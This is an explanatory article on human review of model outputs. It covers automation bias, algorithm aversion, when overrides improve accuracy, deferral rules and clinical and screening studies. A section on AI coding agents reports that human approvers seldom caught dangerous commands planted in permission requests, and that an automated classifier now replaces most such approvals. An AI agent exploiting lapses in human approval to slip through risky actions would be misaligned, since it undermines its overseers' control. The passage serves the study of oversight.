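# Human correction of model outputs and automation bias in manual overrides

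## What it means to correct a model's output

Human correction of model outputs means that a person checks what a statistical or machine-learning model produces and changes it where it looks wrong. Judges do this with scores that estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and doctors do it with diagnostic software. Some laws now require it. The subject draws on two older bodies of research. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and engineers have worried about the people who supervise automatic machinery since at least the early 1980s.

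A manufacturer's software uses a product's past sales to predict that shops will order 600 units next month. The demand planner, who uses such forecasts to decide how much to make, knows that the product will be on promotion that month, but the software never receives this information. The planner therefore raises the forecast to 650. If shops then order 660, the change has removed most of the error. If they order 580, the change has made the forecast worse, even though the promotion was real. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied planners in this position at four British-based companies, and the figures for the case where shops order 580 are theirs.

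The promotion is private information, which here means anything with predictive value that the reviewer knows and the model does not use. It counts as private even if the whole sales department knows about it.

### Forms of correction

The planner made an adjustment, which is a change to a number the model produced. When the model produces a decision, the reviewer can accept it or replace it with a different one, and replacing it is an override. Both are corrections, whether or not they make the output more accurate. An adjustment can be partial, so a planner who half believes in the promotion can add 25 units instead of 50. An override usually can't be, so a social worker who half believes a report of child abuse still has to decide whether to send an investigator.

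A person can also intervene earlier by changing the model's input. The planner might enter the promotion as data and let the software calculate the new forecast. The person's judgement can also be an input. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two requests one could make of the planner. The usual request is for a complete forecast of demand. The alternative is to ask only how far the model's forecast should move to account for information the model lacks, which spares the planner from re-estimating what the model has already estimated. In both cases the model determines the final forecast, because it sets how much weight the planner's answer gets.

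*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* lists established ways of combining human judgement with models, including using judgement as a model input, adjusting the model's output, and combining two separate forecasts. It also lists "quantitative correction of human judgment", which reverses the roles by using a formula to correct the person's judgement.

Review can also come after the goods have shipped or the decision has taken effect. By then the reviewer often knows the outcome and can use it to fix the individual case or change the model. Fildes and Goodwin recommend holding a post-mortem after every large forecasting error, and writing down the reason for every adjustment so that it can be examined in the post-mortem. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record such reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

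### What the training data leave out

The case for correcting a model's output is strongest where the records it learned from fall short. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides notation that helps distinguish these shortfalls. X is the recorded facts about a case, which the model uses to predict Y, a recorded outcome. The person deciding the case cares about Y\*, which Y is supposed to measure, and may also have Z, context missing from the records. The person does not always have more information than the model, because some organisations withhold part of X from their staff and some datasets are too big for anyone to read.

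The first shortfall is a lack of similar cases. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a loan officer whose applicant has an irregular but legitimate income. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The applicant's file is complete, but the training data contain too few people who live from gig work, so the system applies patterns it learned from borrowers with a different kind of working life. The officer may know why the income varies and, just as usefully, that the training data include few similar applicants.

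In other cases the data include many similar people but not the variable that matters. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a physician who has a live test result, such as an electrocardiogram, while the model has only the medical record, and a social worker who hears information over the phone that isn't in any database field. The planner's promotion is another example, because more sales records would not help if none of them included which products were on promotion.

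The classic example comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. An equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible person would disregard the equation. A "broken leg" has since become the standard name for a fact that the formula omits and that all but settles the case. Formulas omit such facts because they are rare. Even a researcher who thought to record broken legs among cinema-goers would have too few cases to estimate their effect. Meehl's example is persuasive because the fact is plain and its effect is beyond dispute. Neither is true of a hunch that the professor seems tired, though it may feel much the same to the person who has it.

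The third gap is harder to see because past decisions create it. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge let the defendant go. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to describe data in which earlier human choices determine which outcomes are recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) formalizes the effect, writing D = 1 for cases where the human decision allowed the outcome to be seen. The user of the model wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given the recorded facts. Training on the available cases yields P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance given both those facts and a judge's earlier view that release was acceptable.

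A model's risk estimate can be far from the true rate, as an invented example shows. In the court's records, 100 defendants look identical, but in the courtroom the judge learns that 60 of them have family and work in town and 40 do not. If all were released, 6 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 would miss their trial. The judge releases the 60 and detains the 40. The records now show 6 failures among 60 people, so the model assigns a risk of 10% to anyone with this record. The true rate is 22% for the whole group and 40% for those detained. A judge who knows what earlier judges were reacting to can see that the 10% does not apply to a defendant without ties. But the records can also hide a judge's mistakes, because they would look the same if the 40 had been as reliable as the 60.

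When a judge overrides a recommendation to release and detains the defendant, the correction is hard to score because nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) met this obstacle when they set out to compare an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve. Better modelling does not simply remove the problem. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) tried five ways of treating defendants who were denied bail, using three machine-learning models and court data from Pennsylvania. They warn that a system trained on such data can feed old decisions back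 into new ones. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem can arise wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

Finally, the records may be complete but measure the wrong thing. A hospital that wants to find the patients in greatest medical need may train its model on the cost of their care, because the billing system records cost. Guerdan and colleagues observe that cost and need can move in opposite directions, since a treatment programme may raise a patient's costs while improving the patient's health. They also cite the use of re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system that predicts clicks to find out what people prefer, although people often click without thinking. In these cases the reviewer may know what the prediction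 is for. A nurse, for example, may know that a patient's bills are low because the patient cannot get to the clinic.

A reviewer who aims at the real goal will look mistaken when scored against the recorded one. One of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin studied was a retailer whose forecasters would raise a figure of 500 units to 550, and their adjustments looked awful when measured against actual sales. The forecasters were often choosing a level that demand would seldom exceed, so that the shelves would not run empty, rather than estimating likely sales. That partly excuses them, but they still called the result a "forecast" and left other managers to read it as the most likely level of sales.

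### Following too readily, refusing too readily

A gap in the data gives a person grounds to intervene, but the person may not notice it or act on it. Engineers studied this problem long before courts or banks used machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

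Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare an operator to step in. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also lacks a sense of the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this. Continuous monitoring does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

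Unlike a loan office, the plants she wrote about could fail within seconds, so some of her argument applies only to control rooms. The division of labour is similar, though. When a model handles the routine cases, the reviewer gets the unusual ones and has fewer routine ones to learn from.

Bainbridge argued that when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, asking a person to confirm that those decisions are right is "an impossible task". The person cannot retrace the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Her description is fair if the reviewer has only the computer's own inputs, but too strong if the reviewer has information the computer lacks. The doctor in Meehl's story has such information and so does not need to check the equation.

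In the 1990s, aviation researchers named the failure to intervene "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated output, or the lack of an alert, over other available evidence. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whose work with pilots Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, as when pilots in a flight simulator shut down a healthy engine after following an automated checklist. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude without triggering an alert, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter and the flight plan disagree.

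Because that definition includes the words "against other available evidence", a pilot who follows a faulty instruction that is consistent with every instrument reading has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people whose workload leaves no time to check, and people who comply out of fear, such as a doctor who stays within a prescribing system's recommendations to avoid being flagged as an overprescriber. Real cases are seldom this easy to classify. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) include the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The system involved no AI, and there was substantial evidence that it was at fault. But a researcher they quote blames a gross failure of management, and hundreds of prosecutions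 are hard to explain as lapses of attention.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at available contrary evidence. In the strong form, people have looked at that evidence, and may even have reached the right answer on their own, but follow the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as akin to negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference, in which people discount their own judgement because the competing one comes from the system.

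An anonymous reviewer of their article doubted that the strong form is a bias, since someone unsure of a case may be rational to trust a system with a good record. The authors reply by returning to the loan officer, who thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but is not confident. The officer accepts the high-risk label because the system has usually been accurate, despite knowing that its data underrepresent gig workers. The reply works for this officer, who had a specific reason to distrust this score. It is weaker as a general test, because the authors also infer misplaced trust from decisions that turn out wrong, and anyone who defers to a better predictor will sometimes be wrong. Showing bias requires either a known gap in the system's data, as in the officer's case, or a run of cases in which deference did worse than the person's own judgement would have done.

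The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's output even when the model is more accurate than the person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularised the term in 2015 with work on people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Engineers had already spoken of the "disuse" of automation, and Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She did not record whether the operators ran it worse than the automation did, and without knowing that, nobody can tell aversion from good judgment. Identifying automation bias similarly requires knowing what other evidence the person had.

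### What human correction is supposed to achieve

Organisations that keep a person in charge of a model's output expect several things, only some of which concern accuracy. The most familiar expectation is that the reviewer will catch errors, such as a faulty sensor reading or a score that makes no sense for the case. Another is that the reviewer will add information, as the planner does with the promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues) describes this as the ostensible purpose of the most common forecasting routine in supply-chain companies, where software makes the first forecast and planners alter it for exceptional circumstances.

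Another claim is that people who are allowed to change a model's output may be willing to use a model they would otherwise ignore. If the model is better than they are, the benefit of using it could outweigh a few poor changes. Human correction is also defended on grounds of legitimacy. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial part in automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. A related but separate claim is that somebody should be accountable for a decision that can deprive a person of their liberty or livelihood. Jovchevski and colleagues describe this as a duty to exercise human judgement where the stakes are high, which the operator fails by deferring to the system against the evidence.

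Review can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and adds no information, but the organisation can still name a person who signed off.

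## When a correction improves on the model

Suppose an organisation wants review to make decisions more accurate, and the task has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. Three numbers then settle whether review helps. The model's error rate, e, is the share of cases it gets wrong. The catch rate, s, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and the false-correction rate, f, is the share of the model's right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Review repairs s·e of all cases and spoils f·(1 − e) of them, so it changes accuracy by

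s·e − f·(1 − e).

### The break-even ratio

A reviewer can catch most of a model's errors and still lower accuracy by changing too many correct outputs. Suppose a model is right in 90% of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors but wrongly changes 15% of its correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 700 of the 1,000 errors and introduces 1,350 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 83.5%.

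When a model is right 90% of the time, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a low rate of false correction can undo the benefit of a high catch rate. Review improves accuracy only if s/f, the ratio of the catch rate to the false correction rate, exceeds (1 − e)/e, where e is the model's error rate. Here that threshold is 9, so a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors must spoil fewer than 7.8% of the right outputs. If the model is right 98% of the time, the threshold is 49, and the same reviewer can spoil no more than 1.4%.

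A reviewer can therefore start to lower accuracy without getting any worse at reviewing. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer in the example raises accuracy to about 81%. If the organisation then buys a model that is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. With a 98% model, the loss is more than 13 points. The reviewer begins to do harm once the model's accuracy passes about 82%. The organisation could easily miss this, because accuracy after review still rises with each new model, from 81% to 83.5% to 84.7%. It can never pass 85%, because this reviewer makes 15% of correct outputs wrong however good the model is.

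Overrides as a group must meet the same condition, so more than half of them must be right. In the worked example, only 700 of 2,050 are. The condition also provides a test for private information. In Meehl's cinema example, where the probability of going is 0.9, a new fact justifies predicting that the professor will stay at home only if it is more than nine times as common among similar professors who stay at home as among those who go. A broken leg easily meets this test, but looking tired almost certainly does not.

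How often people override a model does not by itself show whether they improve on it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two-thirds of the recommendations of an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

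*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged, with advice from an AI, whether used cars were overpriced. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. The break-even ratio was therefore 3, meaning that overrides would improve accuracy only if participants rejected wrong advice at more than three times the rate they rejected right advice. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a ratio of 1.4. Their final accuracy was 63.9%, about 11 percentage points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. Participants had little private information, since they saw much the same photographs and specifications as the AI and the study excluded professional dealers.

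Some participants also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Those who saw both additions were right 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for those who saw neither. They did better because they overrode less, which helps whenever most overrides are wrong. Both their catch rate (35% against 44%) and their false-correction rate (23% against 32%) were lower, so they had not become better at spotting bad advice.

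### When errors differ in cost

Missing a fracture usually does more harm than putting a healthy wrist in plaster, so the number of errors repaired and the number introduced should each be multiplied by the harm per error. In the worked example, the reviewer introduces 1,350 errors and repairs 700, which lowers accuracy. Review still reduces total harm if a repaired error would have done more than 1.93 times as much harm as an introduced one.

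A correction improves on the model only if it fixes an error rather than creating one. Overriding "no fracture" either fixes a miss or creates a false alarm, while overriding "fracture" either removes a false alarm or creates a miss. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) notes that the label a model assigns likewise determines which kind of error the model can make. A single catch rate for both labels can therefore hide the fact that a reviewer is removing less harmful errors and adding more harmful ones.

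Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of checking, and r the chance that the field is wrong after a person has checked it. Checking has the lower expected loss when

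q < 1 − r − c/L.

As an invented example, if an error costs £200, a check costs £4 and 3% of checked fields are still wrong, a person should check every field with less than a 95% chance of being correct. If an error costs only £20, the threshold drops to 77%, so no single confidence threshold suits every field. Using such thresholds to hand some cases to a person is a form of deferral, which the next section covers.

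### A reviewer who never loses

The used-car participants did worse than the AI they were checking. An ideal reviewer would never do worse, because they know how reliable the model and their own information are, and how the two are related, and always make the decision with the lowest expected loss. Seeing the model's output cannot hurt this reviewer, who can always ignore it. Private information cannot hurt either, because the reviewer overrides the model only when all the evidence together favours doing so.

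Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use this ideal to analyse real reviewers. They first ask whether a person decides better with the model than without it, whereas the break-even formula compares the reviewed decisions with the model's own. For squared error and similar measures, they prove that the improvement equals the most an ideal user could gain from the output, minus a penalty for how far the actual user's decisions depart from the ideal. The model makes the person's decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the gain.

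The gain can be large even when neither source is much use alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system, drawing on separate evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but a second raises it to 83.1%.

To work out the gain more generally, Amin and colleagues treat the available evidence as a pool of small clues, some held by the person and some by the model. The overlap is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. If it is 100%, the output contains nothing new for the person, who may still have clues the model lacks. For an ideal user, the gain rises with the model's accuracy and falls with the overlap. It also falls with the person's skill, because a more skilled person has less uncertainty left to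 remove. A benchmark score measures only the model's accuracy, so a model with a higher score may add little for an expert who reads the same X-rays.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work. A model that improves by drawing more clues from the same pool will pick up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly constant proportions. The argument assumes the model draws at random and no longer applies if the model gains a new source of clues, such as a sensor.

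### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a doctor's reading of an X-ray gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a fracture, but the physical examination lowers those odds by a factor of four. The odds are now 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of a fracture, so the doctor leans towards "no". Software then examines the same X-ray and also reports odds of 3 to 1. If it has detected only what the doctor already saw, its report should not change the doctor's estimate. A doctor who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by three again, gets 9 to 4, or 69%, and switches to "yes".

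In the framework of Amin and colleagues, a person who makes this mistake benefits from any model as long as the overlap is below 50%. Above that, a weak model does harm because it adds too little new evidence to make up for the double-counting. Suppose that background knowledge and the person's own evidence each supply one unit of precision (the inverse of variance), and that the overlap is 70%. A model with half a unit lowers an ideal user's expected squared error from 0.500 to 0.486, but raises the neglectful user's to 0.512. The neglectful user starts to benefit when the model reaches 0.8 units, but at about 1.06 units the model does better alone. Complementarity occurs only between these two values, and with these figures it disappears once the overlap passes 75%.

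Amin and colleagues conclude that if models keep improving while people go on using them equally badly, the model alone will eventually be the best choice. For an ideal user, the model alone is never strictly better, so training people to recognise overlap would postpone the point at which the model does better without them.

The same team extended the framework to yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They added a second quantity, trust, which is the weight a person puts on the AI's evidence relative to the weight it deserves. With full trust, double-counting can do harm once the overlap exceeds 50%. If the person gives the AI half the proper weight, that threshold rises to 75%. Too little trust therefore protects people who double-count, but it also wastes more of what a strong AI offers.

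Double-counting alone does little harm in this version. For a person who is right 76% of the time unaided, fully trusts the AI and already holds 90% of its evidence, the formula gives a worst-case accuracy of about 75%. This occurs when the AI is fairly weak, so upgrading from a very weak AI to a fairly weak one can lower the person's accuracy.

There is some evidence that professionals make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the dependence between the predictions and their own information.

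Kong and colleagues tested their version on ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, far below the level at which double-counting could do harm, so these data test undertrust more than correlation neglect.

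Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the AI alone. When they disagreed with the AI, they took its answer in about 70% of cases. A simulated rule that took the AI's answer in 92% of these cases raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI alone. With Llama, workers did about as well as the AI (79.5% against 78.7%), and the simulated rule did worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, whereas the rule used only the workers' stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question.

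### Conditions for complementarity

Complementarity requires the final decisions to be more accurate than those of the model or the person alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for complementarity without assuming anything about how people weigh evidence. They check the person's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision against the truth.

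Their Human Correction condition holds if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person keeps a judgement that conflicts with it. Their Algorithmic Correction condition holds if the person's first judgement was wrong in more than half of the cases where the person gives it up for the model's. If the person never abandons an answer on which the two agree, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the model is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because final decisions that are more accurate than the model's are then also more accurate than the person's.

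Campagner and colleagues also give a general version for people who sometimes reject an answer they and the model share. One of its two inequalities is the break-even formula in different notation, and the other is the same calculation against the person's unaided accuracy.

They applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the model's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate s and f for each set.

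| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | Final decision | s | f | s/f | s/f needed to beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
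| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

Clinicians made better diagnoses with the model than without it in all seven. In the first four, however, they would have done better still by accepting every output, because their overrides made the model's diagnoses worse overall.

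The theorem follows from arithmetic, so these counts could not have refuted it. They show how often its conditions hold in practice, but the sample is mixed. Five of the seven studies used a simulated model, and the spinal study, which had the largest gain, used only 12 images.

The model was more accurate than the clinicians in the four failures and less accurate in the three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but the counts do not establish that. The knee radiologists caught 66% of the errors of a model that outperformed them, while the colorectal endoscopists caught 42% of the errors of a model that did not. A more accurate model also raises the ratio that reviewers must reach, so failures would be concentrated among the more accurate models even if nobody were discouraged. To separate the two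 explanations, researchers would have to give the same clinicians models of different accuracy.

### The personal cost of disagreeing

A reviewer can judge the evidence correctly and still not act on it, unlike the neglectful user, who misjudges it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who combines a recommendation with private information from the courtroom and estimates risk correctly. The judge also faces a personal penalty for any mistake made by going against the recommendation. The penalty may come from an audit, bad publicity, or the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, where the judge measures losses relative to the recommendation.

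Suppose that detaining someone who would have caused no trouble counts as a loss of one unit, and a release that goes wrong counts as a loss of four. A judge who minimises expected loss releases anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and a bad release against that advice would add a personal loss of four units for the judge. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 4), or about 11%. The judge sees that a defendant has family in court and a job to return to and, after also considering the recommendation, puts the risk at 15%. The judge believes release is the better decision but orders detention, so the private information has no effect even though the judge interpreted it correctly.

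McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a higher personal penalty never makes people follow recommendations less, and never improves their decisions from the organisation's point of view. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. The pressure may also be lopsided, since a release that ends in a crime attracts attention and a needless detention seldom does.

One remedy is to withhold the algorithm's recommendation where its prediction is uncertain. The judge then has no recommendation to defy and can use what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, if withholding a recommendation doesn't leave the judge personally worse off, some policy of this kind does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone.

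McLaughlin and Spiess's conclusion that pressure to comply does only harm assumes that the judge is otherwise ideal. About two-thirds of the overrides by participants in the used-car study replaced right advice with wrong answers, so a penalty for disagreeing might well have made them more accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge a related exception, where the judge and the organisation disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Whether an employer should make overrides easier or harder therefore depends on how good its reviewers' overrides are.

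### What theory leaves to measurement

These frameworks show what follows if reviewers double-count evidence or fear an audit, but not how many reviewers do so or how strongly, so they cannot supply the values of s and f. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) avoids assuming an answer. It treats a recommendation much as a medical trial treats a drug, and describes people by what they would decide without a recommendation and whether they would follow one.

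A reviewer's catch rate can also depend on the model and its settings. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports on people who checked pairs of faces selected by four commercial algorithms, with about 200 reviewers for each. Reviewers accepted genuine matches at similar rates for all four algorithms, so their false-correction rates were similar. Their ability to detect false matches varied between algorithms and declined at settings with a higher false-match rate. An organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate would need to measure it again after changing the algorithm or its settings.

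## Dividing decisions between model and reviewer

The break-even calculation assumes that a person reviews every output. An organisation can instead send the person only some of the cases, or show them something other than a finished answer. The table compares six arrangements for handling a loan application, starting with full review.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the loan officer does |
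|---|---|---|
| Full review | Scores every application | Accepts or overrides every score |
| Deferral | Decides most applications and hands over the rest | Decides those handed over |
| Selective recommendation | Recommends a decision on some applications only | Decides every application |
| Evidence | Picks out the facts that matter most | Decides every application |
| Human input | Combines the officer's answer with its own data and decides | Answers a question about the applicant |
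| Thinning review | Decides every application | Checks every decision at first, and later a sample |

### Reviewing everything

AI coding agents provide large records of full review. These agents use a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, one of the most widely used agents, asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for its work.

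Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate may be reasonable. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

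The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, but this was equally true early and late in a session. Anthropic, which used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, also had a commercial interest in it. The experiment measured only catch rates, so the classifier could still be the worse reviewer if it also blocked a great many harmless commands.

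Private information may explain why users treated plans differently. They know what they want built, which helps them judge a plan but is little help in judging whether a single command is safe.

### Handing over uncertain cases

With the classifier in place, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Another simple deferral rule is to have a person decide every case where the model is less than, say, 90% sure.

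A confidence threshold doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy. If a model has a 70% chance of reading a blurred X-ray correctly and the radiologist has a 60% chance, the model should keep the case despite its low confidence. If the chances are 92% and 97%, the radiologist should take the case despite the model's high confidence.

A learned rule takes both into account. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) recounts, Madras and colleagues framed deferral in 2018 as a way to make the model and the person more accurate and fairer together. Mozannar and Sontag then set it out as the task of training two functions at once. A predictor gives the answer, and a rejector determines which cases go to the person. The training data contain the facts of each past case (X), the true outcome (Y) and the person's decision (H). Training looks for the pair of functions with the fewest errors in total,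 counting the predictor's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest. With unlimited data, the best rule would hand over a case when

P(H = Y | X) > max P(Y = y | X),

where the maximum is over the possible answers y. The left side is the person's chance of being right on a case with these facts, and the right side is the model's. An organisation that wants to save the person's time can require the left side to be larger by some margin.

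Training the model and the rejector together can work better than adding a rejector to a finished model. Suppose a simple model can fit X-rays of adults or X-rays of children well, but not both. Trained alone on equal numbers of each, it gets 85% right in both groups. If a radiologist who is right on 95% of the children's X-rays then reads all of them, overall accuracy is 90%. In joint training, the model's errors on children's X-rays stop counting once the rejector sends those cases to the radiologist, so the model can specialise in adults. If that raises its accuracy on adults to 93%, overall accuracy rises to 94%.

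This method needs past cases with both the person's decision and the true outcome, but courts don't have the true outcome for defendants whom judges detained. Finding the best rule is hard even with complete data. Campagner and colleagues cite work by De Toni and colleagues showing that achieving complementarity through deferral is generally computationally infeasible, so practical methods have to approximate.

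Another difficulty is that the person's accuracy was measured while they still handled routine cases. They may become less accurate once they lose that practice, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study's before-and-after design cannot rule out other causes.

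### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

A model can make a very confident prediction about a case unlike any in its training data. Suppose a lender's model rates how irregular an applicant's income is and calculates the log-odds of default as that rating minus 3. The borrowers in its training data had ratings from 0 to 4, which correspond to default risks from 5% to 73%. A gig worker with a rating of 8 gets a risk of 99.3%, which is a more confident prediction than the model makes for anyone in its training data.

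In a formula like this, confidence grows with distance from the point where both outcomes are equally likely, regardless of the number of similar past cases. A rule that hands over every case below 90% confidence would give the loan officer the familiar applicants with ratings from 1 to 4 and let the model reject the gig worker. A learned rejector can fail in the same way, because it also has to extrapolate from the old records.

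Selective labels cause a related problem. In the earlier example of 100 defendants who look identical on paper, the model gives each a 90% chance of returning for trial, because judges had released only those with local ties. A confidence threshold below 90% would therefore send none of them to a judge.

One remedy is to measure separately how many training cases resemble the new one. Another is to send whole categories to the reviewer, such as all applicants with gig work, however confident the model is. Software developers seem to want something like this from coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The first condition depends on how much harm an error could do, which a confidence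 score doesn't measure.

### How AI allocated the reading in Swedish breast screening

A deferral system can also decide whether a case needs a second reviewer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is difficult where radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in south-west Sweden to this standard procedure or to one in which software decided how many radiologists would read the images.

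*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies, that top tenth had contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening.

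The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 or more, they read the unmarked images before looking at the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the software was obviously wrong.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This result showed that AI-supported screening was not materially worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

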